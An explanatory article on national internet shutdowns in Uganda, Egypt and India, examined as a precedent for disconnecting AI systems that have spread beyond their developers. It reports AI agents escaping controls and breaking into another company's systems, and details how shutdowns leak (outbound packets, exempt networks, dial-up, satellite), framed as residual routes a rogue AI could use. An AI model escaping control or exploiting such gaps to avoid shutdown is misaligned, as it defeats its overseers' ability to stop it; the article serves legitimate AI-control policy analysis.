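# National internet shutdowns as a precedent for disconnecting AI systems

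## What an internet shutdown cuts, and the claim about AI it is used to test

An internet shutdown is a disruption of internet access that an authority orders for a population or a place. It can take a whole country or only one district offline, stop mobile data alone, or slow every connection until it is nearly useless. Governments have ordered shutdowns during protests, elections, wars and school examinations, and network engineers and human rights groups have recorded in detail what followed. Their records were not made with artificial intelligence in mind, but they are the closest thing to real evidence on the common claim that someone could simply cut off an AI system on a network if it became dangerous.

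President Trump has suggested that stopping a robot would be easy. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said, in remarks that appear in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). But according to the article, companies can turn off individual servers, while strong AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch would stop them. The debate intensified over the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu treated the incident as a national security matter in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, wants governments to be able to shut down several AI companies' systems at once.

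A company can turn off its own servers without a government's help. But if copies of an AI system are running on machines the company does not own, somebody has to cut networks, and governments are the ones with practice at deliberately doing that to a whole country. Their shutdowns are an imperfect test of disconnecting an AI system. A government that wants to stop a crowd from organising succeeds if most phones go dead, even if a few thousand lines still work, whereas one working line might be enough for an AI system. In another way, people are harder to cut off than software, because they can drive to a border or buy a satellite dish, and software cannot do either without help.

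### How traffic leaves a country

A message from a phone in Kampala to a server in Frankfurt travels by radio to a cell tower, then across the mobile operator's network, and perhaps another company's long-distance backbone, to an international gateway. This is the only point, or one of the few, where traffic enters and leaves the country. A message to a neighbour on a different operator does not have to reach the gateway, because operators can hand traffic to each other at an exchange point, a site inside the country where many networks connect. A satellite terminal, a small dish that sends and receives directly by satellite, can bypass the national gateway.

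Internet traffic can reach its destination only if each network has information about where to send it. The internet consists of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks that one organisation runs with one routing policy. An operator, a university or a cloud company may have its own. Each autonomous system holds blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and announces to its neighbours that those addresses can be reached through it. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, gives the example 132.239.0.0/17. The /17 means that the first 17 of an address's 32 binary digits are fixed, so the prefix covers the 32,768 addresses from 132.239.0.0 to 132.239.127.255.

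The announcements travel by the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. A router at the edge of one network sends the next router a list of the prefixes it can reach. That router adds them to its own table and passes them on, until routers on other continents have a path to the phone company in Kampala. Traffic reaches the company only if the tables hold a path and the routers along it forward the packets, the small units into which internet traffic is divided. An authority can cut the connection by removing the path from the tables or by stopping routers from forwarding packets.

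### Ways to cut it

It can also bypass both by cutting the electricity or the cable. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a guide for the digital rights organisation Access Now, gives several examples. Early in the Arab Spring, Syrian authorities often turned off the power grid in areas where street protests were expected. In Malawi in 2019, somebody attacked the fibre-optic lines with an axe while election results were being sent to the electoral commission. The effect is immediate, and nothing gets through a severed cable. But Dainotti and colleagues point out that someone usually has to go to the equipment, which may be spread over a wide area. Cutting the power also stops everything else that needs it.

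An operator can withdraw its routes from a keyboard. Its routers stop announcing its address prefixes, neighbouring networks delete the path and pass the change on, and soon routers abroad have no route to those addresses. Egypt's government relied heavily on this method in January 2011. Withdrawal removes only the inbound path, so a machine inside the network may still be able to send packets out if its operator's routers keep a route to the outside. But replies can't reach it, and almost everything people do online depends on replies.

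With packet discard, the prefixes stay announced, but a router drops the traffic when it arrives. Björksten classifies one common form of this, the null route, under routing, although it works by discarding packets. The advantage of discarding is that a filter can match packets by source, destination or type of service and let some pass. Filtering this way costs more because, as Björksten notes, equipment on a national scale takes heavy investment and constant maintenance with the vendor's help. Iran had this capability in place by its 2026 blackouts.

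Where most people go online by phone, the authorities can have operators switch off mobile data but leave voice calls and fixed lines working. They can limit this to one city or even one cell tower. They can also slow traffic down. On mobile networks, they usually do this by downgrading 3G and 4G connections to 2G, which runs at well under one megabit per second (Belson 2019, *From Content Blocking to National Shutdowns*). A short text message may still arrive at that speed, but a video will not. Users often cannot tell a deliberate slowdown from a bad network, and Björksten gives this as one reason a government might choose to slow traffic.

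An allowlist turns the logic of blocking around. The authority names the sites, users or networks that stay connected, and the filter drops everything else. Banks and hospitals can then keep working while the public is offline, so a state can bear the shutdown for longer. (An allowlist also means that the country still has live connections to the outside, and that whoever controls an approved machine has one.)

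How quickly a country can shut down the internet depends a good deal on who controls its international connections. Belson writes that if a single state-controlled carrier provides the country's international link, it can withdraw its routes and drop its foreign connections almost at once. If many providers have their own international links, each must act separately, which could take several hours. According to Björksten, Tunisia sends all its traffic through one submarine cable.

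### One order, from regulator to result

According to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026), the Uganda Communications Commission ordered every mobile operator and internet provider to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, two days before a general election. The commission issued the order that same day, citing online misinformation and electoral fraud. Eight days earlier, the authorities had dismissed talk of a shutdown as false.

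Uganda's regulator ordered operators to stop all "non-essential public internet traffic" across mobile broadband, fibre, leased lines, fixed wireless, microwave and satellite links, according to Dawan Africa's *Uganda switches off public internet on eve of polls despite earlier denials* (2026). To limit evasion, its letter to the operators' chief executives also told them to stop issuing new SIM cards and to disable virtual private networks, which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel, on their mobile networks (Daily Nation, *Uganda suspends internet access, roaming calls and new SIM cards*, 2026). An operator that refused risked fines and the suspension of its licence. The directive exempted a list of essential systems such as healthcare, banking and government, but only on non-mobile connections, according to *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026)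 by OONI, a project that collects network tests from volunteers.

The operators complied, and traffic at the national exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Traffic from Uganda to the rest of the world stayed at effectively zero until 11 p.m. on 17 January, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, so it sees a good part of what each country sends.

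The figure of 72 to 1 needs explaining, because the exchange point was exempt from the shutdown. A source inside Uganda told the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, that "a lot of local stuff has broken that shouldn't" (*Internet access suspended during elections*, 2026). If the operators had closed only the international gateways, a fair amount of domestic traffic should have continued. Its near-disappearance suggests that they cut connections much closer to customers, leaving the exchange running with almost no traffic. The exempt lines also matter for AI because they were fixed connections serving institutions, which house servers.

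The shutdown took an evening to carry out, but Uganda had begun preparing weeks earlier by closing off the most obvious way around it, satellite internet. It restricted imports of Starlink equipment in December, and on 1 January Starlink disabled its service for users in the country at the regulator's request.

It is harder to say when the shutdown ended. General access returned on the night of 17 January, after the electoral authorities had declared President Museveni the winner, so the Internet Society logs a shutdown of four days and five hours. OONI's tests then found WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X blocked. According to Cloudflare, the regulator announced full restoration on 26 January, but the Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda* (2026) records services as blocked for 165 days. Traffic graphs cannot show whether misinformation or fraud fell, which was the shutdown's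 stated aim.

### How outsiders measure a shutdown

Anyone can check public archives of BGP announcements to see whether a country's prefixes have vanished from the routing tables. Researchers can also send active probes, which are small test packets meant to trigger a reply, to addresses inside the country. Companies with many users, such as Cloudflare and Google, watch how much traffic arrives from there. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, explains in its post *Growing darkness* (2026) how a jump in failed connections among Firefox users can corroborate an outage.

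Dainotti and colleagues used a network telescope, which is a large block of unused addresses. Any traffic that reaches it is unsolicited, and most comes from malware-infected computers trying addresses more or less blindly. When this traffic stops arriving from a country, machines there can no longer send packets out. The method is useful for the question about AI because it requires no action by users and so shows whether software, rather than people, can still get a packet across the border.

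These measures look at different parts of the network, so they can give different readings of the same event:

| Method of cutting | Prefixes in routing tables | Answers to probes | Traffic from the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or cable cut | Vanish if border routers go down or lose their links | Stop in the affected area | Falls in the affected area |
| Route withdrawal | Vanish | Stop | Falls to near zero |
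| Packet discard | Remain | Stop, except from exempt machines | Falls to whatever is exempt |
| Mobile data off | Remain | May continue from fixed lines | Loses the mobile share |
| Slowdown | Remain | Continue, perhaps late | Falls, much as in congestion |

During Iran's 2026 blackouts, Cloudflare saw almost no traffic, but most of the country's older-style (IPv4) addresses stayed announced, so someone who looked only at routing tables would have thought Iran was online. In Uganda, by contrast, the main outside sources agreed, and even the gap in OONI's data was informative, because volunteers who are offline cannot run tests.

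News reports most often cite NetBlocks, a monitoring group that typically expresses a country's connectivity as a percentage of its ordinary level. In Uganda, it confirmed a "nation-scale" fall on the first evening (Etyang, 2026, *NetBlocks confirms internet disruption in Uganda*). NetBlocks's percentages make it easy to compare cases, but a reading of 4 per cent does not mean that 4 per cent of people are online. The remaining connectivity might come from a bank's servers and a ministry.

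Small shutdowns are the hardest to detect. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) explains that mobile cuts are often local and that mobile traffic is harder to locate. It can also be hard to tell whether an outage was deliberate. When Kenya lost connectivity during protests in 2024, providers blamed undersea cables, but the Internet Society still thinks a shutdown was likely. In Cameroon in 2025, operators reported a fault at a cable landing station, and activists did not believe them.

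### How common shutdowns are

Access Now publishes the most widely used count of internet shutdowns. Its report for 2025, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half the total. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. There were 14 shutdowns of satellite internet, in seven countries, up from four in 2024.

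The total of 313 includes many local shutdowns, and Access Now also counts the blocking of a messaging or social media platform as a shutdown. The Internet Society's separate dataset gives a better idea of duration. Between 2019 and 2025, 70.8 per cent of the incidents it recorded lasted a day or less. Among national shutdowns the share was 83.1 per cent, and the longest lasted 102 days. Many of the recent ones were meant to stop cheating in school exams. States therefore have much more experience of shutting down a network for a few hours than of keeping a whole country offline for months.

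Shutdowns are also unevenly spread. The Internet Society recorded none in North America in those seven years, while Access Now lists one in the United States in 2025. By either count, the United States, which has a large share of the world's AI companies, has almost no experience of shutting down the internet.

### Three situations and four questions

What a shutdown could do to an AI system depends on where the system runs. In the simplest case, it runs only in its developer's known data centres, and the company can disconnect the building or turn off the machines without a national internet shutdown. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI, the difficulty is more that companies do not like to switch off what earns them money. Procedures are changing a little. Axios reports that when OpenAI's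 monitoring flags an agent, staff must now pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

National shutdowns are most directly informative about cases where copies of an AI model have spread to other people's machines within one country. These are copies of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Closing the gateways would make it harder for the copies to reach anything abroad, but they could still communicate with each other at home unless operators also disconnected customers from domestic networks, as Uganda's seem to have done.

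If copies of an AI are running in many countries, one government's shutdown removes or isolates only the copies on its own territory. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with computer worms such as the Morris worm of 1988, which kept multiplying while people unplugged machines. The comparison probably overstates the case, since a worm can run on almost any computer and a large model needs a lot of specialised hardware. Governments might be able to stop the AI by shutting down that hardware, but only if they can find it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists knowing where the chips are as a condition of shutting them down. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, considers shutting down the global internet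 to counter an AI that has already spread across many countries.

Egypt, India, Myanmar and Iran each went about the business differently, and four questions make their shutdowns comparable.

- How fast was it? There are two clocks here. One runs from the order to the first measurable fall in connectivity. The other, the onset time, runs from that first fall to the lowest steady level.
- How complete was it? Some traffic nearly always survives, by exemption, oversight or evasion, and this residual connectivity is what an AI system would have to work with. A near-total blackout leaves only a few per cent of the ordinary level.
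- How did people get round it, how many of them managed, and how long did it take the authorities to close each route?
- Did it achieve its aim? Governments do not always state the real one, and a protest that fades during a shutdown might have faded anyway, so the evidence on this is nearly always weaker than the evidence on speed.

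## Egypt, January 2011

On the night of 27 January 2011 the Egyptian government took a country of 80 million people almost completely offline, which no government had done on that scale before. Protests against President Hosni Mubarak had begun two days earlier, and the government had tried smaller measures first. Ramadan's *Isolation*, a report for an Egyptian free-expression group, states that the government blocked Twitter and a live-video site on 25 January and cut mobile coverage around Tahrir Square, the protesters' meeting place in central Cairo. Gerbaudo's *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’* (2013) recounts how activists soon reached the blocked sites through mirror services. The nationwide shutdown came the night before the next big protest, due on Friday 28 January.

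### The night of 27 January

Dainotti and colleagues reconstructed the shutdown from archived BGP announcements. At 20:00 GMT (10 p.m. in Cairo), routers around the world had paths to 2,928 Egyptian prefixes. At 20:24 one operator's routes to 15 of them disappeared, and over the next two hours the losses rose to 236. The collapse began at 22:12, just after midnight in Cairo. About 2,500 prefixes disappeared within 20 minutes, and by 23:30 only 176 were left, or 6 per cent of the 20:00 total.

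How long the onset took therefore depends on which loss is counted as the first. Counting from the loss of the 15 prefixes at 20:24, it took a little over two hours. But small losses like that can have ordinary causes, and Dainotti and colleagues say it is not obvious which event was the first sign of the outage. They date the onset from 22:12 to 22:34, which is consistent with the network telescope data, where unsolicited traffic from Egypt dropped sharply at about 22:32.

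The routes came back almost as fast. The first returned at 09:29 GMT on 2 February, and 27 minutes later more than 2,500 were in the world's routing tables again. Egypt had been offline for five days and eleven hours.

Other counts of the same night differ, and the best known is much higher. Cowie (2011), chief technology officer of the internet routing monitoring company Renesys, reported in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* that about 3,500 routes had disappeared. The figure puzzled a network engineer on a professional mailing list, because the African address registry listed only 122 blocks of older-style (IPv4) addresses for Egypt. Morrow (2011) replied with several possible reasons in *3500 Egyptian prefixes?*. An operator can split one registered block into many smaller prefixes and announce each separately. Egyptian networks also use blocks registered in other regions, some blocks belong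 to the providers' customers, and the databases that assign addresses to countries contain errors.

The total depends on which prefixes one counts as Egyptian and when one looks. Dainotti and colleagues combined registry records with a database of address locations and counted the prefixes visible at a given moment. *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January*, from RIPE NCC, which allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, monitored 3,089. It included every prefix from the Egyptian allocations that was visible at any time between 20 and 28 January, which gives a larger number than a single snapshot. CircleID's *Internet in Egypt Offline* (2011) started from 2,903 and still found 327 at 02:00 GMT and 239 by the following evening. The proportions differ much less than the totals. CircleID's last figure means 91 per cent of the networks were unreachable, Renesys put it at 93,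 and Dainotti and colleagues' numbers give 94.

The government's main website also went offline at 22:28 GMT, as did that of the state-owned newspaper *Al-Ahram*. Much of the traffic between Europe and Asia crosses Egypt by fibre, and Cowie saw no sign that the shutdown affected it. Withdrawing routes made Egypt's own addresses unreachable but left the cables running, so the government could isolate its population without cutting off its neighbours.

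### How the order reached the operators

Cowie at first called the withdrawals "virtually simultaneous". When he looked more closely the next day, he found that the big operators had withdrawn one after another. Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?* names five (Telecom Egypt, Raya, Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and Internet Egypt) and puts the average gap between them at about three minutes. Cowie reasoned that an automatic switch would have taken them all down together. The gaps looked to him like "people getting phone calls, one at a time". After such a call, an engineer would only need to log in to the routers and change a line or two of configuration, and the network would be gone 30 seconds later.

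It is a good guess, but three-minute gaps are weak evidence for it. Routers sometimes hold routing updates back and send them in batches, and their clocks are not always synchronised. Dainotti and colleagues therefore say that the order of the withdrawals supports "no safe assumption" about the order of the decisions behind them. One independent check, which jsq (2011) posted to a mailing list for network operators, did find the same sequence. jsq had been probing six machines inside Egypt, and they stopped responding in the order Renesys had given. But the probes went out only every 15 minutes, so they can't confirm three-minute gaps.

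Ramadan draws on better evidence that came out later, from a lawsuit against Mubarak's government and from documents that protesters took from the State Security headquarters in March 2011. On 27 January, the interior minister, Habib al-Adly, gave instructions more than once to a group called the "emergency room", made up of ministries, the telecoms regulator and the mobile companies. He ordered the internet shut off throughout the country from that evening, and mobile service shut off for one day from Friday morning in greater Cairo, Alexandria, Suez and Gharbeya. So Cowie was right that people passed the order along, whether or not they did it by telephone. Connectivity first fell less than a day after the order, but it's hard to be more exact because Ramadan doesn't give the hour of the order.

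Preparations for the shutdown, which was carried out in 20 minutes on the night of 27 January, had begun nearly three years earlier. The interior ministry set up the emergency room in April 2008, when activists used Facebook to spread a textile workers' strike, and the group carried out its first trial cut at that time. A second trial, in October 2010, covered ways to block mobile service or internet access in a city or in one or more governorates. Operators had trouble slowing down individual websites and promised to look into it. On 20 January 2011, five days before the first protest, ministers met and recommended activating the group around the clock.

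Geography also made the shutdown easier. According to Dainotti and colleagues, most if not all of Egypt's undersea cable circuits ran back to one building in Cairo, the Ramses Exchange. The building also housed the state-controlled telecoms company's main connection facility and the region's largest internet exchange point.

The operators had little choice. Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law puts every provider under the authorities' direct control in matters of national security, and the government decides which matters qualify. Global Network Initiative's *Provision of Real-time Lawful Interception Assistance* (2017), a guide to the law prepared with Vodafone, explains that this control extends to shutting down an entire network. No judge oversees the decision. The regulator can suspend the licence of a company that refuses, and a company that obeys has a right to compensation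 for its losses. Vodafone said at the time that the authorities had the right to issue such an order "and we are obliged to comply with it", as quoted in RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*.

### What stayed connected

One provider, Noor Data Networks, at first kept all 83 of its prefixes. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank, and most observers assumed that the government had spared it for their sake. Cowie was less certain. He told Scientific American that the government might have agreed to leave Noor alone because of the stock exchange, or Noor might have received the same call as everyone else and ignored it. Ramadan's account supports a deliberate exemption, since she reports that the government moved stock-market information and some other economic operations to Noor. At 20:46 GMT on 31 January,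 all 83 prefixes disappeared almost at once, and they stayed down until the general return on 2 February.

Egypt was not entirely offline even after Noor went down. About two hours later, Thomas (2011), in *Connectivity status for Egypt*, counted 98 visible prefixes, down from about 204. Noor accounts for 83 of those losses. Some of the remaining prefixes belonged to Telecom Egypt, the state operator, or to Etisalat, which according to CircleID had kept 113 of its 676 prefixes on the first night. Dainotti and colleagues found that the largest provider, which they identify only as the state one, announced a few prefixes during the outage that had been absent in previous months. That looks more like an arrangement for somebody than an oversight. On 1 February, Dainotti and colleagues sent test packets from an Italian academic network to some of the addresses the provider was still announcing,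 and machines in at least three prefixes answered.

Automated surveys of the internet show roughly how little connectivity remained. They probe addresses more or less at random, and most addresses have no machine that answers, so on a normal day only 16 or 17 per cent of probes to Egypt reached a destination that responded. During the outage, 1 per cent did. Every address that kept two-way contact throughout the outage belonged to a prefix that had never left the routing tables.

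In 2011, few Egyptian networks used IPv6, the newer kind of address. The handful of IPv6 prefixes all stayed visible throughout the shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues think the operators more likely forgot about them than disobeyed.

### Packets that got out

While Egypt was offline, computers there kept sending packets to California, where Dainotti and colleagues recorded them with a network telescope. Most of the packets had the size and destination port typical of Conficker, a worm that had been infecting Windows computers since 2008. Some came from the prefixes that were still announced, as expected, but others came from networks that the rest of the world could no longer reach.

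Withdrawing the routes had removed only the inbound path to these networks. Routers generally forward a packet without checking whether a reply could get back, and operators often keep a default route, which is an instruction to send any packet with an unfamiliar destination to a larger carrier.

Withdrawing routes therefore reliably stops replies from coming in, but packets may still get out. Conficker depended on replies, because its packets were only requests to open a connection and it could not infect another machine until that machine answered. Infected computers in Egypt kept sending these requests but could not have infected machines outside the country.

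On 31 January, thousands of computers around the world infected with another kind of malware began a coordinated scan for a particular service, apparently on instructions from whoever controlled them. Infected computers in Egypt joined in only after the routes returned on 2 February, when their traffic rose well above its level before the shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues infer that the loss of connection had kept these machines from receiving their orders. The shutdown stopped malware that depended on instructions from abroad, but malware that worked on its own kept sending traffic. This difference would matter for an AI system too.

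To stop traffic from leaving a network, an authority has to discard packets. Libya's government seems to have worked this out within weeks. Its protests began in mid-February 2011, and its network was easier to control than Egypt's because it had only two undersea cables, both landing in Tripoli, and one state-owned operator announced 12 of the country's 13 registered prefixes. On the evening of 18 February, traffic from Libya stopped for about an hour and a half while every route stayed up. Dainotti and colleagues interpret this as a firewall test. Later that night the operator withdrew its routes instead, perhaps because the test had gone badly. The next night it withdrew them again for only an hour, but traffic stayed close to zero until morning, so a filter must have been blocking it after the routes returned. During the third and longest shutdown, which began on 3 March and lasted nearly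 four days, Libya did not withdraw any routes. A few small networks still got packets through, most likely because the government had chosen to let them.

Traffic from a foreign satellite provider's customers in Libya also collapsed on the first two nights. The provider's prefix, which the Libyan operator did not control, stayed announced. Dainotti and colleagues suspect that the government jammed the signal.

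### Ways round the cut

Most Egyptian activists had prepared for blocked websites, but not for a complete internet shutdown. In the days before the shutdown, Ramadan reports, they passed around programs for getting past blocks because they thought the authorities would only block social media. Those programs don't work without an internet connection. A few people had planned for worse. Ahmed Samih, who ran a human rights organisation in Cairo, told Gerbaudo that he had prepared for losing both the internet and mobile phones, and other organisers had published meeting points well in advance.

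Landline telephones mostly kept working, although Ramadan reports that some areas lost them for hours on 28 January. Anyone with a modem and a line that could make international calls could still get online by dialling a provider abroad, a method already old-fashioned in 2011. The French Data Network, a small non-profit provider in Paris, opened a number for Egyptians, who paid only for the call. This bypassed the route withdrawals completely, because the data crossed the border as a telephone call and the caller's computer received a French address, which no Egyptian operator could withdraw. The government could have stopped these connections only by cutting international calls.

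Dial-up had very little capacity. A dial-up modem carries at most 56 kilobits per second, or about 7 kilobytes. At that rate a short email takes about a second and a 20-megabyte video about 48 minutes, and calls over long international lines were often slower. Each caller also occupied one of the provider's modems for the whole call, so a provider could serve only as many people at once as it had modems.

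People could use Speak2Tweet without a computer, but it carried only speech, one message at a time. Engineers from Google, Twitter and SayNow, a voice-messaging company that Google had just bought, built it over a weekend and opened it on 31 January. A caller rang an international number and left a voice message, and the service posted a link to the recording on Twitter. People in Egypt could ring the same numbers to listen to other messages.

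Satellite links were faster. A portable terminal of the period could reach nearly half a megabit per second without using an Egyptian network, but terminals were too expensive for ordinary protesters and belonged to news crews and large organisations.

These routes worked well for getting news out to the world but were much less useful to someone in Cairo trying to find out where a march was going. Text messages were off until 6 February, so most people had to ask someone. A survey that Gerbaudo cites found that over 90 per cent of participants rated word of mouth as important for the protests, compared with 40 per cent for Facebook.

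### Whether the cut achieved its aim

If the government shut down the internet to reduce the number of people on the streets, it failed on the first day, 28 January. Gerbaudo gives estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 people in Tahrir Square on 25 January and more than 200,000 in central Cairo on the 28th. The police lost control of the city that day, and the army's tanks had arrived by evening. Mubarak resigned on 11 February, nine days after the internet came back.

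Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student in political science at Yale, argued in a widely reported 2011 paper that the shutdown made the protests bigger. His reasoning, as Slee (2011) explains it, starts from a threshold model, in which each person in a network joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. A few people have a threshold of zero and go first. Whether the protest then spreads depends on who is connected to whom.

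Suppose that a woman in Cairo will protest if at least a quarter of her contacts do. Online she follows 20 people, and 3 of them (15 per cent) are protesting, so she stays at home. Then the internet goes down and her only contacts are six neighbours, two of whom are protesting. The share is now a third, so she joins them. The shutdown has cut many inactive people out of her network, though nobody's opinions have changed. A shutdown could also keep her indoors, if the only protesters she knew lived across the city and her own street was quiet. The model predicts that a shutdown will change where people protest, but it may or may not increase protest overall.

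Hassanpour's evidence from Cairo fits this fairly well. Before the shutdown, protesters had held a single large gathering at Tahrir Square. On 28 January he counted eight protests in different parts of the city. A Human Rights Watch observer said the police could no longer cope: "There are too many protests in too many places." Hassanpour thought the shutdown had scattered the protest, turned apolitical people against the government, and forced everyone to talk face to face. According to IranWire, he also argued that a constant supply of news can discourage people from joining protests by making the risks clear.

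One of the 15 middle-class activists Gerbaudo interviewed described a cousin who had mocked the idea of a revolution through Facebook but joined the protests as soon as the government cut communications. Another, a football supporter, said he knew many people who had gone out to look for brothers and sisters they could no longer ring, "and they made the numbers increase". These accounts make it believable that the shutdown drew people into the protests, but they can't show how common this was. Gerbaudo found his interviewees through one another, and all of them were activists, whose acquaintances were more likely than other Egyptians to have joined.

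The bigger difficulty is that much else happened on the same day. The protests were already three days old, organisers had been preparing for a big Friday, and the Muslim Brotherhood had come out in support, as Gerbaudo himself points out. Meeting points chosen in advance could have produced several separate marches even with the internet working. The internet also went off across the whole country, so no Egyptian city can serve as a comparison. Mobile service offers a slightly better one, since al-Adly's order named only certain governorates, but he presumably picked the places where he expected the most trouble. Slee found Hassanpour's paper valuable but unconvincing. He thought it blurred social media with mass media, and that its survey of earlier revolutions settled nothing. When the study appeared in a journal in 2014, the title no longer claimed that disrupting the media "exacerbates"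 unrest, and "natural experiment" had become "quasi-experiment".

The evidence that the shutdown strengthened the protests is suggestive at best. It is much clearer that the shutdown did not stop them. By then, the crowds had already formed and could organise by talking to each other.

In May 2011 an administrative court fined Mubarak, al-Adly and the former prime minister Ahmed Nazif a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds for the damage the shutdown did to the economy. Media Defence's *The Case of Communications Suspension and Internet Shutdown* records that the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the fine in 2018. According to Ramadan, the judges held that cutting communications had protected the public interest and national security.

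## India: Kashmir and the local shutdowns

Indian officials order internet shutdowns dozens of times a year under published rules, whereas Egypt's government cut off the whole country once, in a crisis. Most Indian shutdowns cover a district or a state for a few days while the rest of the country stays online, but those that began in Kashmir in August 2019 and Manipur in 2023 lasted for months. India also resembles the Western countries where most AI companies are based more than Egypt does, in that it is a democracy with several competing operators, many international links and courts that can hear a challenge.

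### From the order to the operator

Until 2017, local magistrates ordered shutdowns under Section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a general power to prevent unrest that they also used to ban public gatherings. The central government then issued rules specifically for suspending telecoms. *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors* (2020), the leading Supreme Court judgment on shutdowns, quotes the main rule in full.

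If the police in one district expect a riot, the state's home secretary, the civil servant who runs its home department, can order a suspension and must give reasons. If there is no time for that, a senior authorised officer can sign the order instead, but it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. A police officer of at least superintendent's rank then sends the order, in writing or by secure electronic message, to the operator's "nodal officer". Each operator must appoint one in every service area to receive such orders. The central government's home secretary in Delhi has the same power.

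A review committee of three senior civil servants gets a copy of each shutdown order by the next working day and meets within five working days of the order to decide whether it was lawful. No judge sits on the committee. The 2017 rules originally set no maximum duration. By 2024 an amendment had capped each order at 15 days, according to Creative First, a film-industry website.

The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension Of Services) Rules, 2024* replaced the 2017 rules in November 2024 and kept the same chain of command. An order must now specify the area, the type of service and a duration of no more than 15 days, and the government must publish it. Whoever signs the order must first consider whether other reasonable means would work. The review committee can now set an order aside, whereas under the 2017 rules it only recorded its findings. But the rules don't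 stop a home secretary from signing a new order when the old one expires, and the committee's members still work for the government that issued the order. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* notes that, in the draft version, the same authorities also issued and reviewed orders to intercept messages.

The rules do not set a deadline for carrying out an order or specify a technique. Cutting off one district requires a different technique from cutting off a country, because an operator's address prefixes often serve customers in many places, and withdrawing a route could disconnect people hundreds of miles away. It is simpler to turn off mobile data at the district's cell towers and, if the order covers fixed lines, to disconnect those too.

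### Kashmir goes offline

Jammu and Kashmir is a Himalayan region that India and Pakistan both claim, and it has had an armed insurgency since 1989. Until 2019 the part under Indian control was a state with some autonomy under Article 370 of the constitution. On 4 August that year, the authorities cut mobile phones, landlines and the internet in the Kashmir valley, where about seven million people live. The next day the government in Delhi revoked the state's autonomy, and it later split the state into two territories under its direct control. The shutdown left the valley even more isolated than Cairo had been in 2011, when Egypt left most landlines working.

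The public did not see the orders, but eight eventually reached the Supreme Court. Senior police officers had signed four of them, and the other four were the state home department's confirmations of those orders. The authorities therefore seem to have used the emergency route, even though they had been planning the constitutional change and had sent in thousands of extra troops.

Sources disagree about how much of the state went offline. The government's lawyer told the court that it had never restricted the internet in Jammu or Ladakh, the state's other two regions. But Global Voices' *What do we know about the Great Firewall of India* (2020) reports that service partly returned in Kargil, a district of Ladakh, on 27 December 2019. In January 2020 the government also granted ten districts of Jammu access to a short list of websites, which suggests that some people there did not have full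 internet access. The lawyer's claim may have been true of some fixed lines.

Phone service came back first, and by mid-October the government told the court it had relaxed some restrictions on mobiles and landlines. According to Global Voices' *Supreme Court of India declares internet ban in Jammu and Kashmir* (2020), some hotels, businesses and government offices also got the internet back from October, under certain conditions, while the ban still covered hospitals and schools. Companies had to sign an undertaking not to use social media, VPNs or Wi-Fi, and to open their systems to the security agencies on request. Government hospitals got broadband back only at the end of December. Such exemptions give the state more control over a connection than an ordinary customer would accept, but they rely on the customer keeping the promise.

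### What the Supreme Court decided

Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August 2019. She said the restrictions stopped her from publishing the paper's Srinagar edition from 6 August to 11 October. The court heard the case in November and ruled on 10 January 2020, by which time the valley had been offline for more than five months.

Much of the argument was about whether the government had to disclose the orders. It first claimed that they were privileged, then produced a sample, saying that there were too many orders and that officials changed them daily. The Supreme Court of India rejected this excuse and held that governments must publish every suspension order so that the people affected can challenge it in a high court.

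The judges also held that the constitution protects speech and trade carried on over the internet. They expressed no view on whether internet access is itself a right, because no lawyer had argued that it was. Under their ruling, a government may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must first look for a less intrusive measure. Any suspension must be proportionate and last no longer than necessary. Review committees must re-examine each order every seven working days.

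The court did not, however, restore the internet in Kashmir. It told the authorities to review all their orders immediately and to consider allowing government websites, limited online banking, hospital services and other essentials. Some headlines overstated the ruling by reporting that the court had declared the ban unconstitutional. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) summarises the ruling as allowing even a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate.

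Many states then ignored the ruling's requirement to publish suspension orders. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, counted 127 shutdowns in 18 of India's 28 states in the three years after the ruling. Eleven of those states had not published their orders. Protests accounted for 54 of the shutdowns and examinations for 37. The central government did more to comply, writing the duty to publish and the ban on indefinite orders into the 2024 rules. It left out the seven-day reviews, but the rules limit orders to 15 days, and each renewal should involve a new review.

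The Supreme Court of India was also cautious about enforcing its own ruling. In May 2020, when petitioners asked for faster mobile internet in Kashmir, it referred the question to a committee of officials led by the home secretary in Delhi, whose ministry was defending the restrictions.

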